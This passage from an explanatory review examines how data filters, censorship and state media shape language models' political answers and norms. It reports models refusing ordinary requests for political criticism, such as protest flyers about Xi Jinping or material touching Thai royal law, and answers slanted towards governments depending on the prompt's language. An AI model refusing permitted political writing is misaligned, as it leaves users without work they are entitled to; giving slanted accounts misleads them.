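Even text that does contain features of the dialect may not come from ordinary speakers. Of the C4 texts in which annotators found those features, they judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-generated, while others came from company accounts that imitated the dialect to sell something. About 12% of the documents that the classifier picked out in C4 shared strings of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Rappers often boast or play a character, and web pages seldom label a verse as fiction. A model could take such lyrics as evidence of how speakers of the dialect live, and filtering out more text at random would not correct that impression.

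Deas and colleagues also report that annotators considered 29% of the C4 texts inappropriate for a model to produce. This figure deserves little weight because the annotators agreed on which texts were inappropriate barely more often than chance would predict.

They tested 16 newer filters on equal numbers of documents in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave the African American texts lower scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, which is surprising if the problem is that African American Language doesn't resemble Wikipedia. The African American texts were about a third shorter on average. The GPT-3 classifier gave longer articles higher scores, so length may explain part of the gap.

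In a separate test, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets or lyrics. The filters would thus tend to keep these transcripts, which are the most realistic examples, but few are available online. Deas and colleagues suspect that a developer's choice of sources matters more than the filters do.

### An audit of sentences about people

A filter can also remove text because of who it is about. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on Common Crawl sentences that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (non-transgender) people.

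| Filter | Sentences mentioning cisgender people | Sentences mentioning transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| A list of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT, another toxicity classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Only the blocklist flagged transgender people more often. It also flagged women in 61.4% of sentences, compared with 47.3% for men, while the other three filters showed little difference. Developers could apparently avoid most of this problem by using a toxicity classifier instead of the blocklist.

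It is unclear what the percentages are a share of. They can't describe ordinary web text, because in Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples from the same Common Crawl release, the blocklist removed at most 4.2% of mentions in any group. According to the 2026 paper, the rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, but then the four figures for each group should add up to at least 100%, and those for cisgender people add up to 77%.

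Counting only flagged sentences could produce a gap like the one in the table even if both groups lose the same share of their text. Suppose the filters together flag 5% of sentences about each group, and the blocklist accounts for three quarters of the flags in one group and half in the other. The gap may well be real, since Dodge and colleagues also found that words for sexual minorities often occur in documents that the blocklist removes. But the audit doesn't show how large it is.

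One result looks like an artefact. The blocklist flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned Central America. Because it works by matching words, nearly all of those sentences must have contained a listed word. People seem unlikely to use sexual vocabulary almost every time they mention Honduras or Costa Rica. More likely, the sample contained many copies of one advertisement, or a single ambiguous term accounted for most of the matches. Stranisci and colleagues do not break the figure down by website or term, so it needs checking before it can be used as evidence about Central Americans.

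Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which to remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the ones a filter had flagged. For instance, Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, but one student wanted to keep the sentence as useful health information.

The 88.5% is not an error rate for filters in general, because the researchers included extra sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and these are presumably harder than average. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, rather than to judge whether it was toxic. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their reasons could favor opposite decisions about similar text. They wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work because the advertisements objectified women, and keep others because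 sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented.

The audit also covered three guardrails, models that check messages to and from a finished assistant. All three flagged sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of the former and 21.5% of the latter. Guardrails can change what users see without changing what a model learned in training. If an assistant avoids a subject, researchers can't tell from its answers alone whether the cause was a gap in the corpus or a guardrail that blocked the reply.

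### What happens to the models

These audits all compare texts, and none trained one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text. Dodge and colleagues came closest to linking a corpus to a model. They asked a question-answering model built on C4 to choose between two people in 294,000 questions, such as whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The match is suggestive, but the researchers acknowledge that they had not shown a causal link, and the comparison does not show whether filtering made the bias better or worse.

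A proper experiment requires training the models from scratch. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than current assistants. For one set of models, they started with a version of C4 made without its blocklist and removed documents that scored above various Perspective thresholds. They then measured how much toxic text each model produced and, after some extra training on each task, how well it recognised toxic text and answered questions on other subjects. The table shows the percentage change from a model trained on all the text.

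| Text removed | Text left | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Documents with a blocklisted word | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | not given |

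The main evidence in favour of filtering is that the strictest toxicity filter halved toxic output, and a moderate one cut it by a quarter with little downside. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier achieved nearly the same reduction as the blocklist while removing about a third less text. But the researchers used Perspective both for most of the filtering and to score the output. If Perspective misclassifies a harmless dialect as abuse, a model that has learned to avoid the dialect will score as less toxic.

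The drawbacks are smaller and harder to measure. Longpre and colleagues list two sets of results for models trained on unfiltered C4, and these differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test of toxicity recognition. A decline of 1% or 2% could therefore be noise. The decline under the strictest filter is more convincing, though it came mostly from two collections of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers. On the hardest of these, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6.

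Having less text to learn from is unlikely to fully explain why the models got worse at answering questions, though Longpre and colleagues note it as a possible cause. Their quality classifier removed slightly more text than their toxicity filter (27% compared with 24%), yet it made the model 1.2% better at answering questions, while the toxicity filter made it 2.0% worse. The quality classifier also increased toxic output by 11%, which fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that such classifiers leave most harmful sentences in place.

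None of these tests covered ordinary conduct, but recognising toxicity is partly a test of an injunctive norm, because the model has to predict which remarks people find offensive. Filtering out abuse also removes the replies of people who object to it, so a model has fewer chances to learn what others consider unacceptable. On that reading, heavy filtering improved the models' own behaviour but made them somewhat worse at judging behaviour. The experiment didn't test whether filtering also changed their beliefs about descriptive norms, such as how often people insult each other, swear or get drunk.

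Developers may do better to keep some toxic text in their training data. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained small models on C4 mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous message board notorious for abuse. Adding 4chan text made the base models more toxic. It also made toxicity easier to distinguish from other features in the models' internal activity, so the researchers could suppress it afterwards with less damage to the models' other abilities. If this works for larger models, developers could stop discarding frank accounts of sex or drunkenness for fear of what a model might repeat, although 4chan users are hardly typical of the people who write such accounts.

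## Does censorship or state control of the media change what models say?

If a data filter removes too much, a developer can return to the raw crawl and apply a milder one. This doesn't help when a government has kept text off the web or filled the web with its own text. Most of the evidence on whether such control affects what language models say comes from China, and nearly all of it is about politics.

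### Two Chinese encyclopaedias

China blocked the Chinese edition of Wikipedia on and off until May 2015 and has blocked it continuously since. Most people there instead use Baidu Baike, a similar site run by the search company Baidu. Yang and Roberts (2021) report in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* that Baidu Baike has stricter rules, requiring editors to register under their real names and reviewers to check every edit before it appears. On pages about leaders, politics and the military, editors may cite only government media. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page about the exiled activist Wu'erkaixi, the site returned an error. Developers still have good reason to train on Baidu Baike, which had about 16 million entries in 2019, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia.

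Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings that other researchers had trained on the two sites. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. For a target word $t$, a set $A$ of positive words and a set $B$ of negative words, the association test calculates

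$$s(t,A,B)=\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(t,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(t,b).$$

Suppose that in Baidu Baike's embedding, the word "camera" has cosine similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 with two positive words, and 0.4 and 0.3 with two negative ones. Its score is the positive average minus the negative average, or 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10. If two other surveillance words score 0.30 and −0.10, the three average 0.10. Suppose the same three words score 0.20, 0.00 and −0.20 in Wikipedia's embedding, an average of zero. The effect size is the difference between the two embeddings' average scores divided by the standard deviation of all six scores, which is 0.10 / 0.19, or about 0.5. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

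To check whether chance could produce such a gap, the test reassigns the scores to the two sites in every possible way. These six scores can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and seven of those splits give a gap at least as large. The p-value is therefore 0.35, and three words would be far too few to conclude anything.

The actual test used longer lists of target words and two sets of comparison words. One set reflected the themes of Chinese propaganda, with positive words about stability and prosperity and negative words about chaos and decline. The other came from a general dictionary of words that express approval or disapproval. In the table, a positive effect means the target words had more positive associations in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia.

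| Target words | Effect with propaganda terms | Effect with general evaluative terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 0.09 (p = 0.32) | 0.73 (p < 0.01) |
| Social control | 0.70 (p = 0.04) | 0.68 (p = 0.01) |
| Communist Party | 1.05 (p = 0.02) | 1.39 (p < 0.01) |
| Democracy | −0.50 (p = 0.05) | −0.56 (p = 0.03) |
| Freedom | −0.62 (p = 0.01) | 0.06 (p = 0.60) |

Surveillance is the category closest to a norm about monitoring, but its result depends on which comparison words are used. Baidu Baike's surveillance words were closer to general terms of approval, but not clearly closer to words for stability and prosperity. Words for freedom showed the opposite pattern. The results for the party and for democracy are more convincing because they hold for both sets of comparison words.

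Yang and Roberts also tested whether these associations affect a practical task. They trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled examples and changing only the embedding. Classifiers built on Baidu Baike gave headlines about freedom lower scores, by 0.13 points with the simplest type of classifier and 0.04 with the most accurate. Overall accuracy was almost the same with both embeddings, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss this difference. For headlines about surveillance, none of the three types of classifier showed a significant difference, so the favourable word associations did not carry over to this task.

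Yang and Roberts acknowledge that this comparison cannot isolate the effect of censorship. The two sites have different writers, and review and real-name registration probably affect who volunteers as well as what they write. The sites may also cover different subjects. If Baidu Baike has more entries on security products, for example, words such as "camera" would often appear next to "reliable" even without censorship. Censorship has also affected Chinese Wikipedia, so it does not show what Baidu Baike would have been like without censorship. Yang and Roberts cite research by Zhang and Zhu on a 2005 block of Chinese Wikipedia, which reduced contributions even from users outside China, who had lost many of their readers.

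### State-scripted news in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) follows state-controlled text from the corpus into the model in a project of six studies, five of them on China. It uses the term "state-coordinated media" for two collections of Chinese news: about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government-written scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

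The first study searched for this material in CulturaX, a public training corpus based on Common Crawl. The researchers counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. Of the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

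Two research assistants compared pairs of texts just above the cut-off for a match. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other 95%. But most matching documents shared only some passages with the state article, often because a web page combined several unrelated texts, so a match does not mean that the entire document is propaganda.

Removing government websites from a corpus would leave most of the matching documents in place, since only 12% came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Waight and colleagues think this is mainly because standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese web, sometimes without any instruction from the authorities.

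The paper also reports that CulturaX has 41 times as many state-coordinated documents as Chinese Wikipedia documents, a figure the researchers repeat in their publicity. This figure exaggerates the difference because they identified state-coordinated text by its wording but Wikipedia pages by their web addresses, which misses Wikipedia text copied to other sites. When they matched Wikipedia by its wording too, the ratio fell to about 12.

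OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for signs that their models had memorised state-coordinated text. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of it, gave five commercial models the first ten words of each, and checked how closely the models reproduced the rest. The models produced nearly the right ending for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They did so at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, such as a website's disclaimer that it does not endorse the articles it reprints. The opening words of the state phrases had a wider range of endings in the corpus, so these phrases were not simply easier to guess.

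Memorisation is good evidence that the models were trained on these phrases, probably many times. It does not show what share of the training data the phrases accounted for, since a model can memorise a slogan that is a tiny part of its training data. It also does not show that the phrases changed the models' answers.

### Training a model on scripted articles

The third study is the only one of the six in which the researchers changed the training data themselves, so it gives the most direct evidence of cause and effect. They started with Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They gave copies of it continued pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

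- scripted newspaper articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- random CulturaX documents of similar length, after removing any that resembled state-coordinated text

The researchers then trained each copy on the same 6,706 instructions, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. They asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a model trained on the same instructions but no extra Chinese text. If the extra text made no difference, GPT-4o would pick the copy's answer as more favourable about half the time.

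After 6,400 training examples from scripted articles, it won almost 80% of them. The researchers continued to 64,000 examples, by which point the models differed like this:

| Extra training | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power |
| Random Chinese web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | No, it has a hybrid system |
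| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country |

The order is less clear in other answers. When the researchers asked whether China's local elections are fair, the model trained on unscripted news gave the most critical answer. The one trained on random web text wrongly described the elections as part of a multi-party system.

All three sets, including the two controls, made answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from training on any Chinese web text. But scripted articles had the largest effect, so neither the Chinese language nor exposure to state-controlled news can account for all of it. Answers about other countries changed much less, which suggests the model hadn't just become more positive about everything.

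The unscripted articles are a loose control because the topic categories were as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics". The scripted articles may have contained more reports of party congresses and leaders' speeches than the unscripted ones. If so, some of their extra effect came from their subject matter rather than the script.

The random documents also come from a web where censors could delete criticism before anyone collected the pages. If that made the pages more favourable to the government, comparing them with scripted articles understates the total effect of state control. But the pages may be more favourable only because Chinese writers think better of their government than the average English-language author does, in which case the comparison doesn't understate the effect. The experiment provides no way to tell which explanation is right.

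The figure of almost 80% measures how often one answer was judged more positive than another, not how much more positive it was. A model that became very slightly more positive in every answer would score 100%. Waight and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o rate whether each answer, on its own, was positive about China. Scripted articles again had the largest effect.

Real pretraining would probably dilute the effect. Llama was trained on the scripted articles after everything else, and models tend to be more influenced by recent training data. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority, 2026) gives this as a reason for caution. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. The effect also depended on the later instructions, and was smaller when they were translated into Chinese. However, repeating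 the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, so the effect isn't limited to one old model.

### The same question in two languages

The effect on Llama was strongest when the researchers asked questions in Chinese and weaker in English. It also carried over to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. If commercial models learned from similar material, they should also be more favourable to China's government when asked in Chinese than in English.

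In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which language each prompt had been in. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

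That average includes some questions about other countries on which most raters preferred the Chinese-prompted answer, and others on which most preferred the English-prompted one. The researchers also ran a larger version of the study with AI judges and a somewhat different set of questions.

| Model | Chinese-prompted answer judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
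| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

In this version, Chinese prompts also tended to produce more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea. Each company's larger model had the wider gap between languages, so greater ability did not make the answers more consistent.

The fifth study used 822 prompts that users had typed into ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The gap between languages appeared again. Waight and colleagues also examined 98 ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics. In 46 of them, users asked it to write something, typically a school essay or a work document, and in 29 they asked for facts or opinions. A favourable slant could therefore end up in text that people hand in or publish as their own.

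Language is a serious confound in both studies. People who write in Chinese might view China's government more favourably than people who write in English. A model might also infer from a question in Chinese that the user lives in China, and give an answer it predicts the user will like. Either effect could produce the gap even without propaganda. The near-chance result for other countries doesn't rule out these explanations, because both effects would show up mainly in answers about China.

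### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study helps with this problem, because people in free countries also write about home in their own language. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. They asked four models 134 political questions about each country, in both that language and English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

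In countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, answers in the national language tended to favour the government more than answers in English did. In the freest countries, including Norway and Denmark, the national-language answers were similar to the English ones or more critical. A general habit of writing more kindly about one's own country in one's own language would not explain this difference, because Norwegian answers should then have favoured Norway too. Flattery is also unlikely to be the full explanation, unless models flatter Turkmens more than Norwegians.

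Another possibility is that some languages make any answer sound more positive. To check this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared, although answers about China were somewhat more favourable in languages from less free countries. Using Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the reference language made little difference, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese as the reference.

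Countries that differ in press freedom also differ in many other ways, though. Turkmen and Tajik have few speakers and presumably little text online, and government websites could make up much of it simply because few other organisations publish in those languages. Approval of the government may also vary between countries for reasons unrelated to the media. Where people hold back criticism out of fear, as Hong Kong's Twitter users appear to have done after 2020, the text would look the same as if they were content. Waight and colleagues describe this result as correlational and base their argument on how well the six studies fit together.

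### Newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and companies had largely retired the models it tested by the time it appeared. The researchers therefore repeated several of the studies with newer models and published the results on a companion website. The page *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the relationship with press freedom also persists.

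The new percentages are not directly comparable with the old ones. In the original study, a refusal counted as an answer and usually lost when compared with a real one. The new version drops any question that a model refused in either language, which removes 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The dropped questions are probably the most sensitive ones, and the gap on them could be unusually large or small.

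DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows that comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a bias present in both. Its Chinese-prompted answers won only 59% of the time because its English answers were already strongly favourable to China, which left little room for a gap. *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing different models' answers in the same language. On that measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. Language can't explain a difference between two models that are both answering in English, but the developer's later training can, and DeepSeek's involves deliberate suppression.

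According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models can also complete more of the state-coordinated phrases than the original models could. Part of this increase may come from changes in the method. The researchers told the new models to continue the text without commenting on it, and let them write up to four times as much. The scoring software looked for the right ending anywhere in the answer. But these changes also applied to ordinary web phrases, and the models still completed the state-coordinated phrases more often than the ordinary ones.

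### Added praise and missing criticism

Propaganda and censorship can have the same effect on a model's predictions, even though propaganda adds accounts to the corpus that nobody would otherwise have written and censorship lowers $s$, the chance that an existing account survives.

Suppose people write 100 articles about a mayor, 30 of them critical. If the mayor's office publishes another 30 articles that praise him, the critical share falls from 30% to 23%. If the office instead has nine critical articles deleted, 21 of the remaining 91 are critical, which is also 23%. A model that learned only how often people criticise the mayor would be equally wrong in both cases.

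A developer could do more about added articles than about deleted ones. Added articles are still in the corpus and tend to repeat the same phrases, which is how Waight and colleagues found so many of them. Deleted articles can be recovered only if someone saved a copy earlier. Deletion can also remove criticism entirely, whereas added praise can only make it rarer. If the mayor's office removes all 30 critical articles, a model has no criticism to learn from.

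The Llama experiment tested only the effect of adding text. The nearest evidence on deletion is an odd result in Yang and Roberts's study. They expected activists and dissidents to have worse associations in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia. This held for associations with propaganda terms (an effect of −0.91), but for general evaluative terms the effect was 0.50 in the other direction.

Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike mentions these people too rarely for training to place their names reliably. Of the 18 people on the list, 12 had more links from pages on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Chinese Wikipedia is much smaller. This supports their suspicion that text is missing. Missing text explains the scores less convincingly, because scarcity should make both effects weak and uncertain, and neither was. If Yang and Roberts are right, censorship left the embedding with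 little information about dissidents rather than with negative associations.

Independent text can also be missing from a corpus without any censorship. FDD's *AI Amplified Narratives Measuring Propaganda in LLM Citations* (2026), from an American advocacy think tank, notes that most major established news sites block AI companies' crawlers and that many prominent Western outlets charge readers. State media are usually free to read. When a developer can collect a government's version of an event but not a newspaper's, the corpus shifts towards the government's version, even if officials never considered AI. Waight and colleagues have found no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models, though they expect some governments to start.

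### From politics to everyday norms

Waight and colleagues measured favourability to governments, not norms of everyday conduct. They asked, for example, whether a leader is a dictator and whether a country's courts are corrupt. A model could praise the Communist Party and still estimate correctly how many people in Shanghai jump queues (the descriptive norm) and how much others mind (the injunctive norm).

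In the first study, state-coordinated text was concentrated in documents about politics, which gives some reason to expect a smaller effect on everyday subjects. However, 1.64% is an average across all subjects, and we can't infer much about family life or work from football and weather. If scripted news often features selfless volunteers and honest officials, a model trained on it might overestimate how common they are. The researchers didn't test this with any of their retrained models.

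A small additional study looked at the vaccination schedules that different countries recommend. Its results suggest that institutions other than state media can also influence models, especially through languages used mainly in one country. This topic is closer to daily life, but a schedule only contains official advice, so it doesn't show how many parents follow it or what they think of those who don't.

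Research on refusals is closer to the question of social norms, because it concerns what people may say. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten commercial models for material criticising the governments and leaders of ten countries. Five of the countries, including China and Thailand, restrict such criticism by law, and the other five, including Japan and the United States, are relatively permissive. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

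The averages combine models that behave very differently. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for political material about any country.

The researchers sent their requests from Australia, so a model that refused because of Thai law was applying that law far too widely. It could have learned to do so from uncensored text. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned Thailand's laws against insulting the king, which foreign newspapers and encyclopaedias describe openly. DCN, a network of digital rights researchers, stresses in its summary that the study does not establish the cause, and lists biased training data, safety measures and poor testing as possibilities.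 Google made both Gemini 3 Pro, which refused many of the flyers, and Gemini 3 Flash, which refused none, so the cause may well be how a company trains and configures each model.

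## Do models trained on different corpora hold different norms?

Companies train and configure each assistant differently, so comparing finished assistants reveals little about what they learned from their corpora. A better test keeps the architecture and training procedure fixed, changes only the text, and measures which norms each model picks up. Researchers have run several experiments like this, but the measures are disputed.

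### How value probes work

The simplest value probe asks a model a survey question and records the answer. Base models often don't follow such instructions, so researchers also use word probabilities. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, built sentences such as "People in Germany believe divorce is always justifiable" and paired each with a version ending in "never justifiable". For each pair they calculated

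$$\Delta = \log p(\text{approving sentence}) - \log p(\text{disapproving sentence}).$$

If a model gives the approving sentence twice the probability of the disapproving one, $\Delta$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. One phrase may be more common in English than the other, which would shift every score. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over five pairs of judgements, such as "right" and "wrong". They then rescaled the results to run from −1 to 1.

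A stance score combines many answers to differently worded questions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used 239 policy statements from online tools that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. Each statement came in six versions, including a negation, and the researchers combined these with 12 different instructions. They sampled 30 answers to every combination, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. The stance of model $m$ on policy $p$ is

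$$\text{Stance}(p,m)=\frac{1}{|J_p|}\sum_{j\in J_p} a_{p,j}\,r_{m,j},$$

where $J_p$ is the set of statements that bear on the policy. The term $a_{p,j}$ is 1 if agreeing with statement $j$ means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. The term $r_{m,j}$ is the model's average answer, from −1 for constant disagreement to 1 for constant agreement.

Suppose a model gives the following answers to three statements about expanding the welfare state, after the researchers have reversed its answers to the negated versions.

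| Statement | $a$ | Answers that agree | $r$ | $a \times r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare should be free three days a week | 1 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The state should cut unemployment benefits | −1 | 30% | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| The state should pay for dental care | 1 | 45% | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The stance score is 0.8 divided by 3, or about 0.27, which is mild support. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because a model would get one either by answering at random or by firmly supporting half the measures and firmly opposing the rest.

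### Wording, answer order and the missing question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, make the strongest case against trusting these probes. They gave five assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Then they reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These small changes in format often shifted the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

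Indirect questions did no better. Khan and colleagues asked the assistants to choose between versions of a job applicant's cover letter that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the assistants for reasons before their rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues retested an earlier finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. When they gave GPT-4o four options, none of them neutral, it again favoured some of the 11 countries. When they added a neutral option, it chose "No preference" every time. They conclude that the way the question was asked had largely created the preference. But post-training may have taught GPT-4o that neutrality is the acceptable answer, in which case the forced choice could expose a real preference that the neutral option hides.

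Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Time Machine Experiments*, that researchers' choices of prompts, test items and responses can themselves produce the contrast a study reports.

Sensitivity to wording matters less when researchers compare two models with the same probe. If listing "agree" first adds 0.15 to both models' scores, the difference between the scores stays the same. Probes are therefore more useful for controlled experiments than for deciding whether a model "thinks like" a Brazilian or a Turk, although the comparison is still biased if the wording affects one model more than the other. Averaging over 72 wordings, as Ceron and colleagues did, also reduces the effect of any single wording.

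Averaging can't fix a probe that measures the wrong norm. Both of Mohammadi and colleagues' sentence templates measure approval of a behaviour (the injunctive norm), not how common it is (the descriptive norm). A model could correctly predict that nearly everyone condemns cheating on taxes without being able to predict how many people cheat. Yakura and colleagues separated the two norms in a questionnaire, asking human participants how much people value being kind and honest, and then how well people live up to those values. The same pair of questions would make a good probe for models, especially if applied to specific acts such as returning a lost wallet.

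### Comparisons with the World Values Survey

Mohammadi and colleagues compared about 20 models with the World Values Survey, in which people in 55 countries rated how justifiable they considered 19 behaviours, from divorce to taking a bribe. The correlations ranged from −0.41 for a small Qwen model to 0.54 for GPT-3.5. Model size predicted the correlation poorly. The smallest GPT-2 scored 0.21, while a Llama 2 model roughly 600 times larger scored −0.33.

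OpenAI assistants had the three highest scores. OpenAI did not provide the necessary word probabilities, so the researchers asked its assistants for numerical ratings instead. Google's Gemma, the best model they tested with word probabilities, scored 0.44. Some of OpenAI's lead may therefore come from the difference in method.

A positive correlation can also mean less than it seems to, because it is calculated across countries and behaviours together. A model that has learned that people everywhere object more to terrorism than to divorce would do reasonably well, even if it had learned nothing about any particular country.

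Survey respondents rated behaviours from 1 to 10, with low scores meaning disapproval, but the researchers coded missing answers as 0 before averaging. If 80 people give an average rating of 5 and 20 refuse to answer, the country's score falls from 5 to 4. This matters for the question of monitoring because people may well refuse out of fear, which would make their country look more disapproving than it is. If interviewers never asked a question in some country, that country would appear to condemn the behaviour completely. A model that described either country's attitudes accurately would lose marks.

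*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports another common pattern, in which the models' answers for different countries sat close together near the middle of the scale and differed markedly from the survey results. This resembles Eriksson and colleagues' finding that models underestimate how much everyday norms differ between societies. It looks like a general tendency to give moderate answers, but we can't tell from comparing finished models whether the corpus or later training produced it.

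### Three model families and eight policy issues

In a study first released in September 2025 and since revised, Ceron and colleagues compared models with the text they were trained on. They chose three model families with published training corpora that did not overlap: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They drew between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each corpus and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They then used GPT-5.4 mini to identify which documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration. A corpus with 300 documents in favour of a policy and 100 against gets a score of (300 − 100) / 400, or 0.5, for that policy.

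| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 | 0.96 |
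| Preferences | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, but at most 2.55 times as common in the pretraining corpora. These ratios are uncertain because the researchers tested their classifier on news articles, of which 39% were neutral, whereas about 95% of the training documents were. If the classifier mistook 1% of neutral documents for left-leaning ones, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the documents it labeled left-leaning in Dolma 3. On the other hand, it missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. In a separate count, articles from left-leaning news outlets also outnumbered those from right-leaning outlets in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb, so the direction of the skew is probably right.

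The main result is an average correlation of 0.88 between what the documents support and what the models support. Five of the seven comparisons in that average involve versions of OLMo 3. Counting only the base model from each family lowers the average to about 0.82. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 is not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers.

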